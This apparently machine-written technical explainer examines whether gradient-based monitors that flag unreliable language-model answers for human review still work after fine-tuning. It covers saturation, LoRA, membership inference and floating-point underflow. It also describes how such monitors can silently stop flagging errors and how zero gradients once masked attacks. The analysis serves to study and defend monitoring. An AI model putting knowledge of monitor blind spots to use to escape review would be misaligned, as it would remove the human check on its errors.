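# Do gradient-based reliability signals survive fine-tuning on the same domain?

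## Gradient monitors, fine-tuning and the argument that the signal vanishes

A gradient monitor scores how reliable a model's answer is using gradients, which measure how much the model's loss or output would change if its weights or input changed slightly. Researchers first built these monitors for image classifiers and now build them for large language models, which produce false statements as fluently as true ones. In the simplest design, a larger gradient lowers the reliability score because it is taken as a sign that the answer fits poorly with what the network has learned.

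Many organisations that use a language model in a specialised field first fine-tune it by training it further on material from that field. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on that material, and gradients tend to shrink as the loss does. A monitor that relies on gradients might therefore lose its signal in the domain the model was tuned for, which is where people use it most.

### Loss, gradient and gradient norm

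*Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Each pick is among tens of thousands of options, but the mathematics is the same as for a choice between two.

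Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, use the example of classifying a film review as positive or negative. The review contains three positive words and two negative ones. The classifier multiplies each count by its own weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. The result is the logit for "positive", a raw score that can be any number. The logit for "negative" is fixed at 0. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Before training, all the weights and the bias are 0, so both logits are 0 and each option has probability 0.5.

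Suppose the review is positive. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct option, here −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The loss would be 0 if that probability were 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The loss gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight goes up. In this classifier, each number is the predicted probability minus 1, times the corresponding count. That gives −1.5 for the positive words, −1.0 for the negative words and −0.5 for the bias. The gradient norm is the length of the vector formed by these numbers. It equals the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.87.

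Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the two weights become 0.15 and 0.10 and the bias becomes 0.05. The logit for "positive" rises to 0.70 and its probability to 0.67. The loss falls to 0.40 and the gradient norm to 1.24.

A language model has billions of weights, so its gradient has billions of entries, but a single backward pass computes them all. To reduce the average loss, training averages the gradients of many examples to set the direction of each step. The gradient for a single example is called its per-example gradient.

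### What a gradient monitor does in use

Computing a loss requires a correct answer, which nobody has when the model is answering a real question. Monitors usually use an own-answer label instead, which means they treat the model's own output as correct. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) did this with a classifier of handwritten digits in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*. They interpreted a large gradient norm as a sign that the network would need major re-learning if its prediction were true, which they call "re-learning-stress".

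After a language model answers a question, the monitor feeds the question and answer back into the model, computes the loss on the answer's tokens and runs one backward pass. It then reduces the gradient to a single score, most simply the norm over all the weights or over one layer. If the score is above a threshold, the system withholds the answer or sends it to a person for review. Otherwise it returns the answer to the user. The operator normally picks the threshold using a sample of answers checked by hand.

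After its one training step, the film-review classifier predicts "positive" with probability 0.67 for a new review with the same word counts. The monitor uses "positive" as the label and computes a gradient norm of 1.24, whether or not the review is actually positive. If the review were negative, the gradient norm for the true label would be 2.50, but the monitor can't compute that without knowing the true label.

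Some monitors work differently. For example, *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) computes the loss on fixed replies such as "Sure", and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) takes the gradient of the answer's probability instead of its loss.

A model already assigns a probability to each answer, so using that probability as a reliability signal takes no extra computation. The case for gradients rests largely on confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives a high probability. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, point out that no method relying on output probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers can distinguish such errors from solid knowledge. A gradient reflects the sensitivity of every weight, so it may carry information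 that the output alone lacks. It also takes less computation than checking agreement. According to Kamat and colleagues, checking agreement takes 5 to 20 forward passes, while a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

### The kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from either a base model, which has only been pretrained on general text, or a model that developers have already tuned.

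Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example questions or instructions paired with good responses. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining and typically goes over the data several times (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Post-training*). Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million numbers, and a rank-8 LoRA trains about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. A monitor for such a model can compute gradients with respect to either the frozen weights or the small matrices, and the two sets of gradients may behave differently.

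Continued pretraining also uses the next-token loss, but on a large body of plain text from the domain, without questions or model answers. Every token in the corpus is the correct answer to the text before it. The lecture notes *Finetuning and Adaptation* (2026) recommend continued pretraining for domains whose vocabulary and style differ a lot from general text, such as biomedicine, law and finance, followed by supervised fine-tuning.

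In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers. The difference between two scores sets the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, through the same function as in the film-review example, so a difference of 0.7 means a 67% probability. The language model then generates answers, and training adjusts its weights to favour those with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A related method, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* lists as a separate stage, applies reinforcement learning to questions with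 checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. None of these methods directly minimises the prediction loss on a given correct answer, so the argument about vanishing gradients fits supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining most naturally.

### Measuring a monitor: AUROC and calibration

The standard score for a monitor is AUROC, the chance that it gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one. Suppose a monitor gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers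 falsely flagged at every possible threshold, so AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between each bin's average stated probability and its fraction correct, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gives five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6, and three in each group are right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

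A model can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model is wrong half the time and gives every right answer a probability of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. Its AUROC is 1, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. With all the answers in a single bin, however, the average stated probability is 0.985 and the fraction correct is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.485. A raw gradient norm, such as the 1.24 above, is not a probability, so calibration does not apply to it until someone fits a rule that converts norms into probabilities.

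### The argument in five premises

The worry about fine-tuning can be set out as a chain:

1. Fine-tuning brings the average loss gradient on its data close to zero.
2. Each single example's loss gradient then becomes small.
3. The same holds for new inputs from the domain, including those that the model gets wrong.
4. The gradient that training shrinks is the one that the monitor reads.
5. A monitor whose readings shrink can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

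If all five hold, a gradient monitor loses its reliability signal in a domain once the model is fine-tuned on it. The argument fails if any of them is false, though the monitor could still lose the signal for another reason.

The first premise sounds like a description of training. Training tries to minimize the loss, and the gradient of a smooth loss is zero at a minimum. Jurafsky and Martin give a gradient norm below some tiny value as a signal to stop training.

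Premise 2 moves from the average to the single example, which seems a small step. In the film-review example, the training step that reduced the loss also reduced that review's gradient norm by a third. A large network has enough weights to fit many of its training examples almost perfectly, and an example that the model predicts with near-certainty has almost no gradient left. Liew and colleagues also make this assumption in their theoretical work on monitoring, where they prove their main theorem for a model whose loss gradient on the inspected answer is exactly zero.

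Premise 3 extends the effects of fine-tuning to new inputs, since fine-tuning would be useless if its effects stopped at the training set. Lee and AlRegib (2020) build on this expectation in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, reasoning that a fully trained network should not need a drastic update for inputs similar to its training data. This suits their purpose of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it is a drawback for catching mistakes on familiar ones. For example, a question about a drug dose may be worded like thousands in the fine-tuning set, and the model may answer it in the same assured style but with the wrong number. By this reasoning, the gradient stays small because the input is familiar, even though the answer is wrong.

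Premise 4 is plausible because the monitor of Oberdiek and colleagues uses the same kind of loss and the same weights as training. It changes only the label, using the model's own answer instead of the reference answer. When the two answers match, the gradients are the same. A well-tuned model answers most questions in its domain correctly, so the gradients should be the same for most of the monitor's inputs.

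A fixed threshold illustrates the last premise. If an operator sets the threshold at 1.5 on the base model and every reading after fine-tuning falls below 0.1, the monitor passes every answer. Lowering the threshold helps only if wrong answers still produce higher readings than right ones, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. Kamat and colleagues note that gradient magnitude fluctuates with a sequence's length and vocabulary. Once the part of the signal that tracks errors has become tiny, this variation could obscure it.

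### Why it matters to someone deploying a tuned model

Medicine and law are the standard high-stakes examples in this literature, and both Grünefeld et al. and Kamat et al. cite them to explain why reliability scores are needed. Both fields also have specialised language and plenty of text to train on, which makes them obvious candidates for fine-tuning.

A hospital might test a gradient monitor on a base model, find that it works, set a threshold, and then fine-tune the model on its own clinical notes. Suppose the monitor sent 8% of answers to a doctor for review before tuning and sends 1% afterwards. The model may have become much more accurate, or it may make nearly as many mistakes as before while the monitor no longer flags them. The hospital can't tell which from the referral rate alone, so it could lose its human check without noticing. Re-running the original test on general medical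 questions might not settle the matter. If the argument is right, the signal would weaken on inputs that resemble the hospital's own notes, and a public question set may contain few of those.

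## What training makes small: average gradients and single-example gradients

Premise 1 is about an average gradient, and premise 2 is about the individual gradients in that average. Individual gradients of any size can average to zero, because gradients with opposite signs can cancel.

### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Suppose a model has to predict the flips of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Nothing distinguishes one flip from the next, so the model has a single logit and gives every flip the same probability of heads, *p*. If the label *y* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is *p* − *y*.

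The average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7. At that point each head has a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and each tail has a gradient of 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. In ten flips with seven heads, the gradients add up to 7 × (−0.3) + 3 × 0.7 = 0. Premise 1 holds exactly, but every flip still has a gradient of size 0.3 or 0.7. The mean of the squared gradients is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

This 0.21 is the Fisher information of the logit. As van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, explains, the Fisher information of a weight measures how much the model's output would change if that weight changed slightly. Its definition is the expected squared gradient of the log-probability, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For the coin it equals *p*(1 − *p*). Many programs use the labels in the dataset instead, which gives the "empirical" Fisher information.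 The two agree at *p* = 0.7 but can differ elsewhere:

| Predicted probability of heads | Average gradient | Mean square, real labels | Mean square, labels drawn from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 for each head, 0 for each tail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 is overconfident here. Its mean squared gradient is 0.25 on real flips but only 0.09 on flips sampled from its own predictions, because tails produce the large gradients and rarely appear in those samples.

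The last row describes the only way to make every gradient vanish. A square is never negative, so the mean square is zero only if *p* = *y* on every flip, which a model with one logit can't achieve. Now suppose each flip comes with a serial number. A large network could learn which serial numbers go with heads and bring every gradient arbitrarily close to zero, without learning anything that helps predict the next flip. Premise 2 therefore requires the model to memorise whatever it can't predict from the input. Ordinary text contains a lot that can't be predicted. A clinical note that begins "The patient was started on" could continue with dozens of drugs, and a model that has learned the right frequencies still has a sizeable gradient on whichever drug comes next.

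The software library PyTorch normally returns one gradient for a whole batch of examples, which makes it easy to measure the wrong quantity. Van de Ven found that popular continual-learning libraries square this combined gradient instead of squaring each example's gradient first. For the ten flips above, their method gives 0, but the correct value is 0.21.

### Why logged gradient norms are small

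Developers usually log the gradient norm of each training batch. This norm can be tiny even when no single example has a small gradient. For the coin at *p* = 0.7, the average gradient over a random batch of *B* flips has a typical size of √(0.21/*B*). That is 0.46 for one flip, 0.046 for a hundred and about 0.0006 for half a million.

Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, prove a bound on a language model's batch gradient, and the same quantity appears in that bound. A frequent token that follows a given context with probability *q* contributes a term proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)/*B*. When they pretrained a 130-million-parameter model on batches of half a million tokens, the norm of a layer's weights was 1,000 to 100,000 times the norm of its batch gradient. This ratio rose with batch size; in earlier work on image networks, it was 1 to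 1,000. A small logged gradient norm is therefore weak evidence for premise 2.

Gradients also partly cancel within a single answer, because the usual loss averages over the answer's tokens. If the token gradients are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, the norm of their average falls with the square root of the number of tokens. The gradient for a 100-token answer would then have a tenth of the norm of the gradient for a one-token answer, however reliable either answer is.

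### Clean data seen many times, noisy text seen once

People expect gradients to vanish partly because of older experiments. Defazio (2025) writes in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* that batch gradients often end up near zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image datasets that were long the standard tests for training methods. Their labels are nearly all correct, and training passes over them many times. Large language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once, and a text can continue in many ways. Defazio does not expect gradient norms to be zero there, even near a minimum of the loss.

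In long pretraining runs the gradient norm can even rise. Defazio's explanation starts from weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If *x* is the vector of a layer's weights, *g* its batch gradient, γ the learning rate (the step size) and λ the strength of the decay, one step is

*x*′ = *x* − γ*g* − γλ*x*.

Many layers feed into a normalisation step, which rescales their output to a standard size. Doubling all the weights of such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss is flat in the direction of *x*, and *g* is at right angles to *x*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

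‖*x*′‖² = (1 − γλ)²‖*x*‖² + γ²‖*g*‖².

Decay shortens the weight vector and the sideways gradient step lengthens it. When the two effects balance, the length stays constant. Dropping a tiny term in λ² then leaves 2γλ‖*x*‖² = γ²‖*g*‖², or

‖*g*‖ / ‖*x*‖ = √(2λ/γ).

The formula contains no term for how well the model fits its data. In one test, Defazio trained an image network with γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The predicted ratio was 0.045, and the normalised layers settled at that value. Developers usually lower the learning rate γ towards zero by the end of training, which raises the predicted ratio. A hundredfold cut in γ multiplies it by ten. The actual ratio lags behind because small steps change the weights slowly.

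Defazio trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, and its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. Scaling the weight decay down along with the learning rate removed most of the rise and lowered the loss. The derivation behind this correction assumes that a steady state exists and that normalisation directly follows each layer, which is only loosely true of language models. The correction worked anyway, which is good evidence that the explanation is right.

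This rise probably matters little for supervised fine-tuning, because a run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show it and most fine-tuning runs are far shorter. It is more likely to appear in long continued pretraining. But the scaling argument matters more generally for monitors, because halving the weights of a normalised layer leaves every answer unchanged but doubles every gradient in that layer. If fine-tuning changes the length of the weight vector, a threshold set on the base model can fail even though the layer still ranks the answers in the same order.

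### What LoRA brings to zero

A layer tuned with LoRA has the weights *W* = *W*₀ + *BA*, where only the small matrices *B* and *A* change. Let *G* be the average loss gradient on *W*. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, would drive *G* itself towards zero. By the chain rule, the gradients on the small matrices are

gradient on *B* = *GA*ᵀ

gradient on *A* = *B*ᵀ*G*.

LoRA training has converged when *GA*ᵀ and *B*ᵀ*G* are both zero, but *G* can still be large. Take a 2 × 2 weight matrix with *A* = (1, 0) as a row and *B* = (1, 0) as a column. Then *GA*ᵀ is the first column of *G*, and *B*ᵀ*G* is its first row. Training brings the three entries they cover to zero but doesn't constrain the fourth. By the same reasoning, convergence with a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves 4,088² of the 4,096² dimensions of *G* unconstrained, or 99.6%.

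That figure counts directions and doesn't measure how much of the gradient's length lies in them. Training adjusts *A* and *B* to reduce the loss, so the directions they cover may contain much of the original gradient, and *G* could still shrink considerably.

An extreme case is the start of training, when LoRA normally has *B* = 0, so *B*ᵀ*G* is zero whatever *G* is. A monitor that read only the gradient on *A* would then report zero for every answer, right or wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore record only the gradients on *B* in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, where they attach an untrained adapter to a model to detect which texts were in its pretraining data.

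Premise 1 therefore depends on which weights the monitor reads. After LoRA fine-tuning, the average gradient should be near zero on the adapter but need not be on the frozen weights, so a monitor that reads the frozen weights may keep more of its signal. But a non-zero average can't by itself distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for every answer in the domain.

### Small gradients as a sign of training data

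Some of the best evidence on single-example gradients comes from privacy research. Membership inference attacks are methods for detecting whether a particular text was in a model's training data, and some use a small gradient as a sign that it was. The AUROC of such an attack is the chance that a random training text has a smaller gradient than a random unseen one. It would be close to 1 if fine-tuning shrank gradients only on the examples it used, and 0.5 if fine-tuning shrank them equally across the domain or not at all.

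*Pandora's White-Box* (2024) applied this idea to language models. It starts from the near-zero average gradient on the training data but calls this "only a loose motivation" for expecting a small gradient on any one text. The only version of the attack that worked on pretrained Pythia models used the largest entry in the gradient on the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens).

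The unseen texts have to resemble the seen ones, or the attack may just detect a difference in subject or date. Zhang and colleagues' detector feeds eight statistics of each adapter gradient, including its average size and how concentrated it is, into a small classifier. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts, but only 0.64 (Wikipedia) and 0.59 (web pages) on two parts of MIMIR, a benchmark whose seen and unseen texts are much more alike.

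Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, avoided this problem by splitting each dataset at random. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on news classification (AG News), chatbot conversations (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA), using 8,000 to 10,000 items per task. They then compared 512 seen items with 512 unseen ones. After three passes over the data, the gradient norm on the adapter gave these AUROCs:

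| Model | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.568 | 0.512 | 0.545 |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 0.626 | 0.533 | 0.590 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.600 |

Gradients on the input embeddings did about as well for Llama-2, scoring 0.650, 0.567 and 0.624. So a medical question from the training set had a smaller gradient than a new one only about 60% of the time. After ten passes through the training data, the best attack on Llama-2 came close to an AUROC of 1. Ran and colleagues note that all the attacks reach similarly high scores as overfitting increases. But by then the models were doing worse on examples held out from training, so a sensible developer would already have stopped training.

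*TRAP* (2026) gives a reason for this timing. In its fine-tuning experiments, models first learned what the examples had in common and only later what was specific to each one. Validation loss reached its lowest point within a few passes, before most of the memorisation. In some training examples, the answer was a person's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the input. Until the model memorises that number, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over about 10,000 possible answers. The right number then gets a probability of about 0.0001, and the gradient on its logit is about as large as it can be.

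How much a model memorises also depends on the data. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model memorised 0.039% of the sequences in a set of web text and 4.87% in a set of chatbot conversations. Gradients computed before fine-tuning were among the best predictors of which sequences the model would memorise. Sequences that were not memorised may still contain many tokens that the model predicts with near-certainty, so these rates understate how many token gradients vanish. But they suggest that few examples reach the state that premise 2 assumes for all of them.

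### Seen text still contains many errors

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on XSum, a collection of news articles, and examined 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts. The seen texts averaged 354 tokens, and the model's top prediction was wrong on 173 of them on average (49%). The unseen texts averaged 363 tokens, and the top prediction was wrong on 189 (52%).

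When the model's top prediction is wrong, another token has a higher probability than the correct one, so the correct token's probability must be below 0.5. The gradient on the correct token's logit is that probability minus 1, so its magnitude is above 0.5. About half the tokens in the model's own training texts therefore still had large gradients after fine-tuning. Premise 2 is false in this experiment, even though fine-tuning had updated all the model's weights on these texts.

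Fine-tuning still left a clear trace. The attack by Ilić and colleagues compares the model's probabilities with the base model's at wrongly predicted tokens, where the correct token can become much more likely without becoming the top prediction. It reached an AUROC of 0.998 for GPT-2 XL on this dataset. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the AUROC fell to 0.835, and for the smallest GPT-2 it fell from 0.993 to 0.553. The attack uses no gradients, so these results do not measure gradient size, but they suggest that LoRA fits individual examples much less closely, which would leave their gradients larger.

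Training lowers the average loss, but it can raise the loss on some examples. The log-probability of the correct token rose by 0.30 on average across all the seen texts, but fell by 0.15 among those that the attack failed to recognise.

### New inputs, and new inputs the model gets wrong

Premise 3 combines two claims: that gradients shrink on new inputs from the domain, and that they shrink even where the model is wrong.

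The evidence on the first claim is mixed. In the XSum experiment, the log-probability of the correct token rose by only 0.02 on unseen texts (about a 2% increase in probability), compared with 0.30 on seen ones (about 35%). This suggests that fine-tuning barely reduces the gradients on new inputs. But GPT-2 learned from web text in pretraining and probably had little left to learn about news articles in general. A hospital's notes have their own abbreviations and layout, which a base model could learn from some notes and apply to others, so its gradients could shrink on unseen notes too. Ran and colleagues' results for three passes of LoRA are consistent with this, since seen and unseen items had similar gradients. But an AUROC near 0.5 would also result if neither group's gradients had shrunk, and they don't report the norms before fine-tuning.

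The second claim is false if the monitor uses the correct answer as its label. The minimum of 0.5 applies to any wrong top prediction, whether or not the model has seen the text before. The gradient also doesn't vanish by the time it reaches the weights. Glentis and colleagues write the output layer's gradient as the prediction error, *p* − *y* for each token, multiplied by the layer's input, so it can't vanish while both are well away from zero.

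Fine-tuning also does little to correct such errors on new text. Ilić and colleagues found that fully fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 69% of wrongly predicted positions in seen texts and 52% in unseen ones.

In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing wrong answers. They fine-tuned three models on question-answer pairs until the models had memorised them, then compared these pairs with unseen ones, including questions paired with plausible but false answers. For each pair, they took one training step that raised the loss instead of lowering it. For a small step, the rise in loss is roughly the step size times the squared gradient norm, so it indicates the size of the gradient.

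On Llama-3.2 with WikiMIA questions, the average rise was 0.302 for seen pairs and 0.300 for unseen ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier that combined several measurements still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96. One of the most useful measurements was how far the step moved the model's internal state along a fixed random direction, which averaged 0.332 for seen pairs and 0.505 for unseen ones.

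The comparison is imperfect because the unseen pairs also included true answers about recent events, and the step may have been too large for the approximation to hold. Still, it shows that two groups can have similar average gradient norms but differ clearly in the gradients' other effects, which a monitor that keeps only the norm would miss.

All of these measurements use a label that someone supplied, but a monitor normally has only the model's own answer. Suppose the model gives a wrong drug dose a probability of 0.85 and the correct dose 0.10. The gradient on the label's logit has size 0.90 if the label is the correct dose, but 0.15 if the label is the model's own answer.

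## Why confident predictions have small loss gradients

In the drug-dose example, the gradient sizes of 0.90 and 0.15 come from subtracting the label from a predicted probability. This difference, the prediction error, is also a factor in the loss gradient at every earlier layer. A monitor that uses the model's own answer as the label therefore tends to get a small gradient when the model is confident, whether or not the answer is right.

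### The prediction error multiplies every gradient

The last layer of a language model has a weight vector *w*ₖ for each option *k*. It multiplies this vector by the layer's input *h*, which represents the text so far, to get the option's logit, *z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h*. If the label is option 1, the prediction loss is

−ln *p*₁ = −*z*₁ + ln(exp *z*₁ + exp *z*₂ + …).

As *z*₁ rises, the first term changes at a rate of −1. The second changes at a rate of exp *z*₁ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is *p*₁. The gradient on *z*₁ is therefore *p*₁ − 1. Every other logit appears only in the second term, so its gradient is its probability, *p*ₖ. If the label *y*ₖ is 1 for option 1 and 0 for the rest, *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ covers both cases. A change in *w*ₖ alters *z*ₖ in proportion to *h*, which gives

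gradient on *w*ₖ = (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ) × *h*.

The film-review classifier's input is (3, 2, 1), counting the bias as a constant input of 1. This vector has length √14, or 3.74. Before training, the error was 0.5, so the gradient norm was 0.5 × 3.74 = 1.87. After one step, the error was 0.332 and the norm was 1.24. The input did not change, so the norm fell only because the error fell.

The backward pass carries the errors to earlier layers by the chain rule. With two options, the errors on the two logits are −(1 − *p*) and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the label. Any weight θ in the network then has

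gradient on θ = −(1 − *p*) × (rate at which *z*₁ − *z*₂ changes with θ).

The gap *z*₁ − *z*₂ is the logit margin. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for classifiers with many options. The loss gradient is a sum over the rival options, and each term is the rival's probability times the gradient of the gap between its logit and the top one. The rivals' probabilities sum to 1 − *p*, so the loss gradient tends to shrink as confidence rises.

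The margin can become more sensitive during training, which partly offsets the fall in 1 − *p*. But 1 − *p* falls exponentially as the margin grows. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 5 raises a margin from 2 to 10 and makes it five times as sensitive to *h*, but it also reduces 1 − *p* from 0.12 to 0.000045, a factor of about 2,600.

### Five gradients of one prediction

Premise 4 holds only if the monitor uses a gradient that shrinks in this way, and it could use several others. The table gives the sizes of five gradients with respect to the logit of the model's answer, when the model chooses between two options and the other logit is held fixed.

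| What the gradient is of | Formula | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the own-answer label | 1 − *p* | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the answer | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.24 | 0.0099 |
| Loss with a uniform target (0.5 for each option) | *p* − 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Logit of the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss with the true label, when the answer is wrong | *p* | 0.6 | 0.99 |

The own-answer gradient and the probability gradient both shrink as the model becomes confident. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the probability gradient approaches zero as the probability nears either 0 or 1, so an answer with a probability of 0.01 has the same small gradient as one with 0.99. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also appears in the curvature of the loss, so saturation can reduce the curvature too.

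When the loss is computed against a uniform target, the gradient grows with confidence. A monitor that uses this gradient therefore needs the opposite of the usual rule, which flags answers with large gradients. An operator who kept the usual rule would send the most confident answers for review.

The logit gradient doesn't depend on *p*. It equals *h* for the last layer's weights and depends on the input and the network for earlier weights.

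Of the five gradients, only the true-label gradient differs between a right answer and a wrong one with the same probability *p*. At *p* = 0.6, its size is 0.6 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for a right one. At *p* = 0.99, the sizes are 0.99 and 0.01. As confidence grows, this gradient would become an almost perfect detector of errors, but computing it requires the correct answer.

### How training leads to saturation

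A prediction is saturated when its probability is so near 0 or 1 that the loss gradient is almost zero. A network that gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues observed this in small networks that learned addition modulo 113 (*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, 2025). After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates aligned strongly with the direction that enlarges the logits without changing any prediction. Eventually the gradients of a large fraction of the examples became zero, and learning stopped.

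Language models show a related tendency. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 checkpoints from the pretraining of T5, a 220-million-parameter model, and found that the length of its weight vector grew with the square root of the number of steps. They also multiplied all the weights of several pretrained models by 1,000 and compared the hidden representations before and after. In the final layer of T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, so those networks were already close to their saturated limits.

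This result concerns hidden layers rather than output probabilities. But attention layers in a language model also use softmax functions, which can saturate, so a logit gradient that starts at 1 could still shrink as it propagates back to earlier weights.

Rounding can turn a small gradient into exactly zero. Standard software computes *p* first and then subtracts 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate the margin beyond which *p* rounds to 1 and the gradient on the label's logit disappears:

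| Number format | Logit margin | True value of 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The gradients on the other logits stay nonzero up to a much larger margin, about 88, because the software computes them without a subtraction. With logits of 9, −9 and −9 and the first option as the label, the true gradients are about −3 × 10⁻⁸, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Standard 32-bit code returns 0 for the first gradient. Barron and colleagues' fix recovers the lost value by computing 1 − *p* directly from the exponentials of the other logits.

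They describe the extreme margins in their experiments as uncommon in standard large-scale training. The bfloat16 limit is easier to reach, since it corresponds to a probability of 99.6%, which a language model can easily give to the last piece of a long word. Many programs avoid the problem by converting the logits to 32 bits before the softmax, so anyone building a monitor should check that their code does this.

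### Zero gradients in ordinary classifiers

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports loss gradients of exactly zero after ordinary training. The models had to tell filled-in bubbles on scanned ballots from empty ones. One network, a ResNet-20, was tested on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles from a validation set, all of which it classified correctly. Its loss gradient was zero at every pixel of all 1,000 images. A smaller network had zero gradients on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the empty ones, so saturation can affect only one kind of answer. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on either kind of bubble.

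In one worked example, the ResNet-20's logits are 49.2 and −48.6. The exponential of the second is too small to change the sum of the two exponentials (absorption), and its share of that sum is too small to store (underflow). *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) treats these errors as separate types of softmax collapse.

The zeros made the network look far more robust than it was. An attack that followed the loss gradient changed no predictions, even when it could set every pixel to any value. The same attack changed every prediction when it instead followed the gradient of the difference between the logits.

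Researchers had met this problem a decade earlier with defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed training a network on another network's probabilities, with the logits divided by a "temperature" of up to 100, then removing the division when the trained network is used. On handwritten digits, an attack's success rate fell from 95.9% to 0.5%. Gradients became up to 10³⁰ times smaller, and the paper presented this as a sign that the network was less sensitive to changes in its input.

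*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gave a different explanation. The network had learned to produce much larger logits to compensate for their division by the temperature during training. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482, against 5.8 without distillation. Without the division, the loss gradient was so small that it usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by the temperature again would have restored the gradients. An attack that had failed when it used the loss could still find images that fooled the network when it used an objective based on logits.

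An older attack that used logits failed because it ignored how much each logit affected the output. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 barely changes the output, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change it completely. A plain logit gradient loses this information, which the softmax contains.

### Importance scores that fade on mastered tasks

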